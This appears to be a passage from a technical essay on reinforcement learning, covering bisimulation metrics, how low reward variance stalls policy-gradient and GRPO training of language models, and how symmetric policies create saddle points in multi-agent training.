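Under bisimulation, two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each class of equivalent states. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) points out that this definition compares each action in one state only with the same action in the other. It therefore misses symmetries that require relabelling the actions, which MDP homomorphisms can handle.

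The tank states (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1) are not bisimilar, although they become interchangeable once the agent relabels the tanks. If the agent raises tank 1 six times from (1, 2, 3, 4), the total reaches 16. From (4, 3, 2, 1), tank 1 is full after five raises, so the total stops at 15.

Exact matches are rare when a program has to estimate rewards and probabilities from data, so researchers use a distance instead. For a fixed policy, the distance between states s and t satisfies

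d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ W(s, t)

Here r is the expected immediate reward. W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each state has only one possible next state, W is the distance between those two next states.

For the leaking tank, the rewards from (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) differ by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and then 1 at every later step. The discounted sum of these differences is 7.74, which is also the difference between the two states' values, 10 and 2.26. In general, the difference in value can't exceed the bisimulation distance. The two are equal here because the reward from (4, 0, 0, 0) is never lower than the reward from (0, 0, 0, 4) at any step.

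A neural network can learn to place states these distances apart, which lets it ignore irrelevant details of an image, such as the colour of a wall. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, found that if nearly all the rewards seen so far are the same, nearly all states look equivalent, and the network can merge them before the agent has discovered how they differ.

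*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a bound from earlier work. The distance defined above, between any two states, is at most the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. When the reward is 1 at (1, 2, 3, 4) and 0 elsewhere, the agent receives only rewards of 0 until it first reaches the target, so every estimated distance is 0 and all the states it has visited collapse to a single point.

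Such a collapse is premature, because the reward does single out the target and the agent could find it by exploring further. Under the mean-level reward, more data cannot undo the collapse. If the policy leaves the tanks alone whenever the mean is 2.5, the distance between (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1) is exactly 0.

To prevent premature collapse, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong reward the agent for reaching states its model failed to predict. They also train the network to identify which action led from one state to the next. In the tanks, this would push the network to track individual levels, since it has to distinguish "raise tank 1" from "raise tank 2". The agent could then distinguish different orders of the levels but would still have no reason to prefer one order over another.

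Liang and colleagues replace the actual difference in reward with a difference between noisy predictions. They prove that the expected largest distance between states then stays above zero even when every true reward is 0. The proof relies on the noise, so it shows that the states don't all merge, but not that the network separates the states that matter for the task. In their experiments on robot-arm and maze tasks, the full method explored better than recent alternatives.

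*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes the usual distance formula for comparing only the mean rewards of two states, which can hide differences between them. If a policy picks between two actions at random, a state where they give rewards of 0 and 2 has the same mean reward as a state where both give 1. The paper proposes averaging the absolute difference in reward over pairs of actions, which gives 1 in this example instead of 0.

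### Different learners merge different states

Networks also merge states without being designed to. Halvagal and colleagues trained two agents on a maze with six successive left-or-right choices, modelled on an experiment with mice. One agent used DQN, which learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. The other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and learns values only to help with this. The networks were identical up to their output layers, and both agents solved the maze.

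Halvagal and colleagues then measured how similar each network's internal activity was across pairs of states. DQN's activity was similar for states that an MDP homomorphism would merge, while PPO's was similar for states that call for the same action, even when their positions in the maze were not equivalent.

Of all pairs of states, only 2.4% are equivalent under the homomorphism, while 30% share an optimal action. Only 5% of the pairs that share an optimal action are also equivalent, so the PPO result can't be a by-product of the homomorphism.

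The agents also differed in the data they learned from, since DQN reuses old experience and PPO learns from its current policy. To control for this, Halvagal and colleagues trained a version of SARSA, which learns values from its current policy, on a smaller maze. SARSA's activity resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective is the main cause. The pattern also appeared in pole balancing and Pong, though less strongly in Pong.

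The states a network merges may affect what it can learn next. When Halvagal and colleagues moved agents between three Atari games, earlier training helped DQN more often than PPO. The exception was the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the axis of symmetry changes. The tests used three seeds and show a correlation, so they don't establish that merging states caused the better transfer.

If the maze result carries over to the tanks, a value-based agent trained on the mean-level reward would represent (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1) similarly. A designer who later corrected the reward would have to retrain the network to distinguish them. Halvagal and colleagues did not test such a correction.

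### What convergence guarantees

A finite Markov decision process with a discount factor below 1 always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. In such a process, value iteration converges to the same optimal action values from any starting guess. Q-learning, which estimates those values from experience, also converges to them if it stores a separate number for every state–action pair, keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. These results do not guarantee that enough training will produce the behaviour the designer wanted.

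These guarantees concern the reward the agent receives, and they depend on storing the values exactly. Cioba and colleagues note that their guarantee of reaching a symmetric optimum assumes no approximation error and so doesn't apply in practical settings. Results for tabular methods also don't cover policy-gradient methods, whose learning signal can vanish when rewards don't differ.

Even where the theorems apply in full, they don't determine how an agent breaks ties, because the optimal action values are unique but the optimal policy need not be. Suppose the tanks start at (9, 9, 9, 9) under the reward −|m(s) − 2.5|. An optimal agent lowers one tank at each of the next 26 steps and then stops. If it breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered tank, it empties tanks 1 and 2, takes eight units from tank 3 and finishes at (0, 0, 1, 9). If it chooses the highest-numbered tank, it finishes at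 (9, 1, 0, 0). A third agent could also take 26 steps and reach (1, 2, 3, 4). All three policies are optimal and earn the same return.

Baroncini and colleagues describe a related danger in solving one problem as a stand-in for another. If the stand-in has two optimal policies and only one is optimal for the problem that matters, a tie-breaking rule can pick the wrong one even when the algorithm has solved the stand-in perfectly.

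## Why the learning signal vanishes when rewards do not differ

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps along the gradient, the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The gradient depends on how rewards differ among the outcomes the policy is likely to produce. If they don't differ, the gradient is zero, even when the policy is far from the behaviour the designer wanted.

### The gradient as a covariance

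It is simplest to treat a whole run as one outcome y, such as a sequence of moves by the tank agent or a complete answer from a language model. A policy with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, produces y with probability π(y), and the run earns a total reward R(y). The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

Only the probabilities depend on θ. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient is

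∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

where E is the average over the policy's outcomes. The vector ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the parameters must change to make y more likely. Its average is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together. Subtracting the mean reward R̄ therefore changes nothing:

∇J = E[(R(y) − R̄) ∇log π(y)]

The gradient of the expected reward is the covariance between the reward and the gradient of the log-probability. It pushes the parameters towards making outcomes with above-average rewards more likely and outcomes with below-average rewards less likely. If every outcome earns the same reward, whether 0 or 1,000, the difference between each outcome's reward and the average, R(y) − R̄, is always 0, and so is the gradient.

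The rewards in this formula are totals for whole runs. In pole balancing, every step earns 1, but a run that keeps the pole up longer earns more in total, so the gradient is not zero.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a covariance can be, gives a bound on the gradient:

‖∇J‖ ≤ SD(R) × √E‖∇log π(y)‖²

SD(R) is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses this bound to explain why social language agents stop improving once their rewards become uniform. If a run earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and about 0.03 when p = 0.001. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a bound proportional to this standard deviation for language models that answer questions, so a question provides little signal if the model nearly always fails or solves it.

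### Rare rewards and mediocre rewards

Many policies turn adjustable scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Each option i has a score θᵢ, called a logit, and its probability pᵢ is e^θᵢ divided by the sum of the same expression over all options. Raising θᵢ by a small amount changes log pᵢ at the rate 1 − pᵢ and the log-probability of every other option at the rate −pᵢ. Putting these rates into the covariance formula gives

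∂J/∂θᵢ = pᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)

Suppose there are four options with probability 0.25 each, and one earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so the gradient is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for the rewarded option and −0.0625 for each of the others. If the rewarded option has a probability of only 0.001, its gradient falls to 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, which is almost 190 times smaller even though the reward is the same.

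That calculation uses the exact average over all outcomes, but a real learner estimates the average from a sample of runs. If an option has a probability of 0.001, a batch of 100 runs misses it about 90% of the time, and the estimated gradient is then exactly zero.

A common option with a fairly good reward can make a rare option with the best reward even harder to learn. For example, a policy might pick the best option (reward 1) with probability 0.001, a mediocre option (reward 0.8) with probability 0.1, and bad options (reward −1) otherwise. The mean reward is then about −0.82. The gradient is about 0.16 for the mediocre option's logit and 0.0018 for the best option's, so the mediocre option's logit grows about 90 times as fast. Once the policy picks the mediocre option almost every time, nearly every run earns 0.8 and little learning signal remains.

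Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this delay has no upper limit. They compare training on the true reward with training on an altered reward that gives the mediocre option the lowest score. The rarer the best option is at the start, the longer training takes on the true reward compared with the altered one. The proof assumes a single decision, exact gradients and options that share no features, but their simulations with sampled gradients showed similar trends.

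### Flat along an orbit or flat everywhere

A reward can give two states the same value and still differ between other states. Suppose the tank agent is at (9, 9, 9, 9) under the mean-level reward, −|m(s) − 2.5|, and picks each of its nine actions with probability 1/9. If we count only the reward in the next state, lowering any tank's level gives −6.25, while the other five actions leave the levels unchanged and give −6.5. The gradient is about 0.015 for each of the four lowering actions and −0.012 for each of the others.

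The states "tank 1 lowered" and "tank 4 lowered" are on the same orbit and have the same reward, but the reward changes with the total across the tanks. The agent therefore learns to drain the tanks, but the gradient does not favour draining one tank over another.

Any preference already in the policy tends to grow, however. When two options earn the same reward R, the softmax formula implies that the difference between their logits changes at the rate

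(pᵢ − pⱼ)(R − R̄)

While two equally rewarded options are both better than average, training favors the one that is already more likely. Suppose a policy picks A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.6, and that A and B earn 1 while C earns 0. With exact gradients and very small steps, A goes from three times as likely as B to 24 times as likely by the time the average reward reaches 0.99. If A and B start with equal probabilities, exact gradients keep them equal, which can leave training at a saddle point.

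As nearly every run comes to earn the maximum, R − R̄ approaches 0 and the reward stops influencing the choice between tied options. The policy can still change through sampling noise, updates for other states that share the same network weights, and any extra term in the training objective. This change in the policy without a change in its reward is called drift. When all the runs in a batch earn the same reward, a learner that subtracts the batch's mean reward makes no reward-driven update, but one that multiplies by raw, non-zero rewards keeps making random updates.

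The tank agent drifts mainly in how it drains the tanks. Once the mean is 2.5, moving a unit of water from one tank to another takes two actions, and the mean-level reward drops by 0.25 after the first, so the reward discourages the agent from rearranging the levels it has reached.

Training stalls from the start if every state the policy reaches has the same reward. Suppose a single valve raises or lowers all four tanks together, and does nothing if any tank would overflow or drop below zero. The tanks start at (6, 7, 8, 9) and the goal is (1, 2, 3, 4), but the designer rewards only matching the goal's variance, with R(s) = −|v(s) − 1.25|, where v(s) is the variance of the tank levels. The valve can produce seven states, from (0, 1, 2, 3) to (6, 7, 8, 9), and all of them have a variance of 1.25. Every policy therefore earns the same reward, so every gradient is zero and the agent never learns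 to stop at the goal.

In the valve example, the agent already earns the maximum reward, so no learner could earn more. The gradient depends on whether the policy's likely outcomes all earn the same reward, not on whether the reward is symmetric under reordering. The reward of 1 at (1, 2, 3, 4) and 0 elsewhere is not symmetric but can still stall training, while the mean-level reward is symmetric and gives a steady signal.

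### What a value-based learner does

Q-learning, a value-based method, updates its estimate of an action's value after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The update does not subtract a mean reward, so a constant reward still changes the estimates. If every step earns a reward of 1, the task never ends, and γ = 0.9, all the values rise from 0 towards 10. The prediction error falls, which can look like progress on a graph, but no action ends up with a higher value than another.

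When the reward is the same within an orbit but differs between orbits, Q-learning learns that lowering a tank from (9, 9, 9, 9) is better than waiting. The four lowering actions have the same true value, so when a neural network estimates their values, small errors determine which action ranks highest, and the choice can change as the errors change.

When every reward so far has been 0, estimates that started at 0 stay there, and the agent depends on random exploration for its first success. DQN has an advantage only after that success, because it reuses old experience and can learn from one rare success many times, passing its value back to earlier states. A standard policy-gradient learner makes a large update after such a success but then discards the run. Neither learner gains anything in the valve example, since there is no better reward to find.

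Starting values also affect exploration. If a Q-learning table begins at 1 and all rewards are 0, the values of the actions the agent tries will fall. Untried actions then look better, so the agent explores systematically even though the rewards do not differ.

### Reward variance in language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, showed that the problem occurs when developers adapt a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning. They proved that the gradient for a single input has a norm of at most

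6 × L × K × SD^(2/3)

where L is the maximum length of the output and K measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's logits. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the last factor is 0.01. The bound holds whether the expected reward is high or low. They proved a similar result for PPO.

The covariance formula gives a tighter bound for the same models, √2 × L × K × SD, because the gradient of a softmax log-probability with respect to its logits has a norm of at most √2 for each token. Both bounds are small when the outputs the model is likely to produce have similar rewards.

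Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many inputs on which the pretrained model's rewards were low and barely varied. Reinforcement learning barely raised the rewards on those inputs, while supervised training on example answers raised them more. Learning was also very slow in controlled experiments that ruled out poor exploration as the cause.

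Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for randomness did not solve the problem. Supervised training before reinforcement learning did help, because it moved the model towards outputs with more varied rewards. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

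A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, since the gradient could grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, closed this gap. They proved that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

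constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The minimum training time needed to reach a desired improvement depends on the variance of the reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. It also depends on the size of the desired improvement, the output length, the strength of any penalty for moving away from the starting model, and how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. That sensitivity could in theory grow during training and offset the low variance, but experiments suggest that it doesn't in practice.

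The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. The mediocre option studied by Shang and colleagues can slow training even when the initial variance is high.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Developers often judge a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, by its accuracy, meaning the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the language model is equally likely to give any of three answers. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 rank them correctly, and so do rewards of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. But the variance of the second set is 250,000 times smaller, which makes the minimum training time about 63 times as long if everything else stays the same.

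Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward. They also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but scores one good answer far above the rest. Training time with that model is at most proportional to the inverse of the good answer's starting probability. Both results assume a policy that has a separate logit for every answer.

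To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference data, varying the share of prompts that came with the policy's own outputs from 0% to 100%. They built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores while keeping their ranking. They normalised all the rewards to the same scale so that differences in variance would not merely reflect different units.

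| Reward used in training | Reward variance at the start | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% of prompts with the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward directly. Imperfect models did relatively worse with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors.

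After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and improvement was 0.98 for the reward used in training and 0.83 for the true reward. Variance and accuracy combined predicted improvement in the true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it usually is.

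Further experiments used publicly available reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train language models with up to 3 billion. The best reward model depended on the language model being trained, as the theory predicts, because variance depends on which outputs a policy is likely to produce. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

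Multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply their variance by 100, but in preliminary tests rescaling did not change the results. When the gradient is small, random error can dominate a sample-based estimate of it, and larger rewards amplify the error along with the signal.

The theory also applies to hand-designed rewards, because the proof of the minimum time does not depend on where the reward comes from. An invariant reward is the extreme case of compression within each orbit. All states in an orbit receive the same reward, so the gaps between them are exactly zero and no rescaling can restore them.

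### When a whole group earns the same reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models to reason, has its own way of handling the scale of rewards. It samples several answers to each question and compares them with one another. The advantage of an answer determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, gives the formula as

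Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

This is the same standardisation that removed shifts and scale from the tank levels. Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51) both give advantages of about −0.58 for the first three answers and 1.73 for the last. GRPO scales up small gaps in this way whether they reflect real quality or noise in the reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so its advantages are unaffected by a common shift but keep the scale of the rewards.

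If all the rewards in a group are identical, the formula becomes 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the group then contributes no reward-driven gradient. Only the KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still influences the policy, by pulling it back towards a reference model.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small model on 190 maths problems that it had either solved in all of 512 attempts or failed in all of them. During this training, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

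With right-or-wrong rewards, the probability that all G answers in a group earn the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the chance that one answer is right. With eight answers and a 1% success rate, this comes to 0.99⁸, or about 92%, plus a negligible chance that all eight are right. At a 50% success rate it is under 1%. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) calculates that groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers at least half the time only if the success rate is between about 8% and 92%.

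Larger groups help when success is rare. At a 1% success rate, a group needs about 69 answers to have an even chance of containing a right one. But larger groups don't help when the reward gives different outcomes the same score. Eight runs of the tank agent could end in eight different states, each with a mean of 2.5, and one of those states could be the designer's target. If we score only the final states, all eight runs earn 0, so they produce no gradient, and neither would 800 such runs.

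Groups in which every reward is the same are common in practice. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems in groups of eight. Rewards differed in only 45.8% of the groups, and in 37.2% of the groups on logic puzzles.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few processors, reports a more extreme case. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition maths, with eight attempts at each problem. On about 70% of the steps, every attempt failed and the gradient was exactly zero. Verma nearly cancelled the run because it looked broken, but the model was learning from the steps where some attempts succeeded and others failed, which had a mean reward of 0.48. In a different run, on a task far beyond the model's ability, the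 reward stayed at 0.000 for all 156 steps and the model learned nothing.

A flat reward curve alone does not distinguish these situations, so Verma recommends recording the share of groups with identical rewards, counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately. Many all-wrong groups suggest that the task is too hard, and many all-right groups suggest that it is too easy. If rewards still vary within groups while the average reward is near a plausible ceiling, the model has probably learned most of what it can from the task.

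### Recovering a signal

The most direct remedy is to discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and sample again before updating the policy, which *DAPO* calls dynamic sampling. At a 1% success rate, a learner that keeps resampling the same question needs about 13 groups of eight, or 104 answers, for each group it can use. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids some of this sampling by predicting each question's difficulty before the model answers it and keeping questions of intermediate difficulty.

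A question's current success rate does not determine how useful it will be later. If training raises one question from 5% to 20% and another from 55% to 92%, the first starts to produce mixed groups, while the second produces unanimous groups about half the time. Ellison and colleagues therefore run a short trial on 512 questions, estimate each question's success rate before and after, and favour those that move away from certain failure without becoming too easy. On maths, this raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. Dynamic sampling alone reached 38.5%, and the two methods together reached 40.1%. The trial and the two rounds of estimates required 14.7% as many sampled answers as the main training run.

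Other methods reuse questions or change how randomly the model samples its answers. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores questions that recently gave mixed results and returns to them later. This speeds up early learning, but standard training eventually catches up. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the randomness of sampling based on each question's history, so that questions with unanimous results may produce varied answers again. It reports better average accuracy on several maths benchmarks, but in the 2023 experiments on GPT-2 and T5-base, changing the sampling temperature was not enough.

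A model can also learn from unanimous groups directly. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le et al., 2026) rewards answers in all-right groups, penalises answers in all-wrong ones, and varies the size of each token's update with the model's uncertainty about that token. Across six maths benchmarks, this method improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 8.61 percentage points and outperformed methods that filter out unanimous groups. It works because the absolute reward still shows whether the answers were right, information that GRPO's normalisation removes.

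An invariant reward gives no information about the differences it ignores. If eight tank runs finish at eight different orderings of (1, 2, 3, 4), they all get the same reward. Resampling produces more ties, and learning from the tied runs reinforces the wrong orders along with the right one. Partial credit would help only if it measured something that distinguishes the orders.

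## How symmetric policies stall training and how training escapes

Training can also stall when rewards differ widely from run to run. If two equally good options start out equally likely, exact gradients keep them equally likely, even when committing to one would earn more than mixing them. This does not hurt the tank agent at (9, 9, 9, 9), where draining tanks at random works as well as draining one tank first. A plateau forms only when mixing equally good options is worse than committing to any one of them.

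### Why exact gradients preserve symmetry

Let J(θ) be the expected reward of a policy with parameters θ. Suppose that a transformation g, such as exchanging the parameters of two agents, never changes the expected reward:

J(g·θ) = J(θ)

If g only rearranges the parameters or flips their signs, differentiating both sides gives

∇J(g·θ) = g·∇J(θ)

Transforming the parameters therefore transforms the gradient in the same way, a property known as equivariance. If g leaves the parameters unchanged, so that g·θ = θ, the equation becomes ∇J(θ) = g·∇J(θ), so g leaves the gradient unchanged too. A gradient step then adds a symmetric change to symmetric parameters, and the new parameters are also symmetric.

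Arjevani and Field (2019) prove this for groups of length-preserving transformations in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*. They conclude that gradient flow, the limit of gradient training with infinitely small steps, can add symmetry to the parameters over time but cannot remove it. They studied networks that learn from labelled examples, but the proof relies only on the invariance of the function being optimized, so it also applies to expected reward.

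J has this symmetry if the reward is invariant, the dynamics and the starting states share the symmetry, and the policy's parameters can be rearranged to match. Training from a symmetric start can still improve the policy, but it stops once no symmetric change helps, even if an asymmetric policy would get more reward.

### Two agents that must act differently

Suppose two agents each add one unit of water to either of two empty tanks. The designer wants equal levels and sets the reward to 1 minus the variance of the water levels. If the agents choose different tanks, the levels are (1, 1), the variance is 0 and the reward is 1. If they choose the same tank, the levels are (2, 0) or (0, 2), the variance is 1 and the reward is 0. Swapping the tanks never changes the reward. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) analyse a game with the same payoffs, which they call the XOR game, in *Revisiting Some Common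 Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Give each agent one logit, x for agent 1 and y for agent 2. Agent 1 chooses tank 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and agent 2 chooses it with probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). The expected reward is

J = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

When both agents toss fair coins, J = 0.5. Half the runs earn 1 and half earn 0, so the reward variance is as high as it can be. The gradient is still zero, because each agent has an even chance of success whichever tank it picks. Gradient flow changes the logits at the rates

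dx/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

dy/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

If the two agents' logits start equal, they stay equal. If both agents begin by choosing tank 1 with probability 0.8, their expected reward is 0.32. Both drift towards 50–50, the expected reward rises to 0.5, and training stalls.

Close to 50–50, p is about 1/2 + x/4 and q is about 1/2 + y/4. The rates simplify to dx/dt ≈ −y/8 and dy/dt ≈ −x/8, which gives

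d(x − y)/dt ≈ (x − y)/8

d(x + y)/dt ≈ −(x + y)/8

The sum of the logits shrinks while their difference grows as e^(t/8). The 50–50 policy is therefore a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the expected reward rises in some directions and falls in others.

A starting difference δ takes about 8 ln(1/δ) time units to grow to 1, which is about 37 units when δ is 0.01 and about 111 when δ is one millionth. With a learning rate of 0.01, one time unit is 100 updates, so these times are roughly 3,700 and 11,100 updates.

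When the difference reaches 1, the expected reward has risen only to 0.53, and it takes another 32 time units to reach 0.9. On a learning curve, the run that started with a difference of one millionth would look stuck for more than three-quarters of the total time it takes to reach 0.9, although its logits were moving apart throughout.

### Agents that share one policy

Developers often train a single network to control every agent in a team, because the agents can then pool their experience. In the two-tank game, agents with a shared policy both choose tank 1 with the same probability p. If they also receive identical observations and have no memory, the expected reward is

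J = 2p(1 − p)

This is never more than 0.5, as Fu and colleagues note in their proof that a shared policy cannot solve the game. Sharing keeps the logits from separating, so 50–50 is the best available policy. The plateau that is temporary with separate parameters therefore becomes permanent, however long or noisily the agents train.

Memory would change this if the agents played repeatedly. Both could choose at random until their choices differed, and then each could keep repeating its last choice. On average, they would fail once before succeeding in every later round. Identical agents can follow this rule and still act differently because their histories differ once their choices do.

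A simpler solution is to include each agent's identity in its observation. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single shared network can then act differently for each agent.

Fu and colleagues tested this in a grid game where two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge too narrow for both, so one has to step aside while the other crosses. Over three seeds, agents with a shared policy scored −0.64 on average. Agents with separate networks and agents that shared a network but each received its own number both scored −0.48, the best possible score.

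Identity also helped on most of ten maps from the video game StarCraft. The win rate rose from 35.3% to 89.1% on one map, but fell from 92.3% to 90.6% on another. StarCraft units usually see different things, so these gains may not come only from breaking symmetry. Fully separate networks did badly on some maps with many units, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the number of parameters.

Retraining one agent at a time would not help a team at 50–50, because if agent 2 tosses a fair coin, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever agent 1 does. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that once a team with a common reward reaches a local optimum among symmetric policies, no single agent can improve the reward by changing its own behaviour.

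The proof starts from the assumption that one agent could gain by choosing some action more often. If every equivalent agent shifted a tiny amount of probability to that action, the shift would nearly always change the behaviour of at most one of them. The team would gain, so the original policy could not have been a local optimum among symmetric policies.

Coordinated changes by several agents can still help. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside certain degenerate games, a symmetric optimum is stable under small joint changes only if it has no randomness. They tested games with two to five players, two to five actions and random payoffs. The best symmetric policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of these games, depending on the size of the game. In games designed to give the highest payoff when everyone chooses the same action, it was always stable.

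### States with no preferred side

A single agent can face a similar obstacle in the middle of a task. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) calls a state neutral if a symmetry leaves it unchanged, as when a humanoid robot stands evenly on both feet. A symmetric policy has to choose mirrored actions in mirrored states. If it lifts the left foot here, it must lift the right foot in the mirror image, which is the same state, so it cannot lift just one foot. The robot could jump with both legs, but it would land in another neutral state. It can escape only if the environment adds noise or favours one side.

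For the tank agent, rearranging the four tanks in any of the 24 possible ways leaves the state (9, 9, 9, 9) unchanged. In that state, a deterministic policy that treats the tanks alike can only leave them all alone. A policy that lowers one tank chosen uniformly at random also treats them alike, and its first move makes the levels unequal.

Randomness helps less when actions are continuous. Many robot policies choose an average action and add Gaussian noise to it. Suppose an action near −1 lifts the left foot, an action near 1 lifts the right, and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 lifts neither. In a neutral state, a symmetric policy must have an average action of 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the policy would lift a foot less than once in a million steps.

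Abreu and colleagues add that the problem also affects states close to a neutral state, because a neural network's output changes gradually from one state to the next. They address this by not enforcing symmetry near each neutral state. An unconstrained network doesn't need this exception because it can learn to start with the left foot.

### What breaks the tie

Sampling noise is enough to move separate agents off the saddle in the two-tank game, even if their logits start exactly equal. Suppose each update uses one run, subtracts the mean reward of 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.01. A successful run then changes the difference between the agents' logits by 0.005, in a direction that depends on which agent chose tank 1. These changes cancel on average, but any particular sequence of updates leaves a small imbalance, which the gradient amplifies.

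The total effect is similar to starting with a difference of about 0.07. The logits typically reach a difference of 1 after about 21 time units, or 2,100 updates. Averaging 100 runs in each update makes the gradients more accurate, but it extends this plateau to about 40 time units because it reduces the noise tenfold.

Sampling doesn't break every symmetry. If two hidden units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every training example gives them identical gradients, so sampling noise cannot separate them. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) notes that stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a common training algorithm, both preserve this symmetry. Random initial weights avoid the problem by making the units different from the start.

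Random starts also make it extremely unlikely that training will end at a saddle like the one in the two-tank game. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves a result of this kind for language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves. But training may still take a long time to escape a saddle. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) cites earlier work showing that gradient descent without added noise can take exponential time to pass a series of saddles.

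In the two-tank game, making the starting difference ten times smaller adds only about 18 time units to the escape time. Rawal and DeWeese show that deep networks can take much longer to escape. They study networks that learn from labelled examples and start with very small weights (of size ε) in some of their early layers. With two such layers, the escape time grows with log(1/ε), much as it does in the game. With three, it grows with 1/ε, so making the weights ten times smaller makes the escape time ten times longer. With four, the same reduction makes it a hundred times longer.

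The same theory also predicts that escape time is inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between the inputs and the target. When some inputs vary more than others, the contributions of different features can reinforce one another, which shortens the plateau, or cancel, which lengthens it.

An asymmetry in the task can remove the saddle from the 50–50 policy. Suppose one pump is slightly faulty, so that one way of dividing the tanks earns 1 and the other 0.9. The gradient at 50–50 is then nonzero, so two exactly equal logits separate from the first update, and their difference reaches 1 after about 15 time units.

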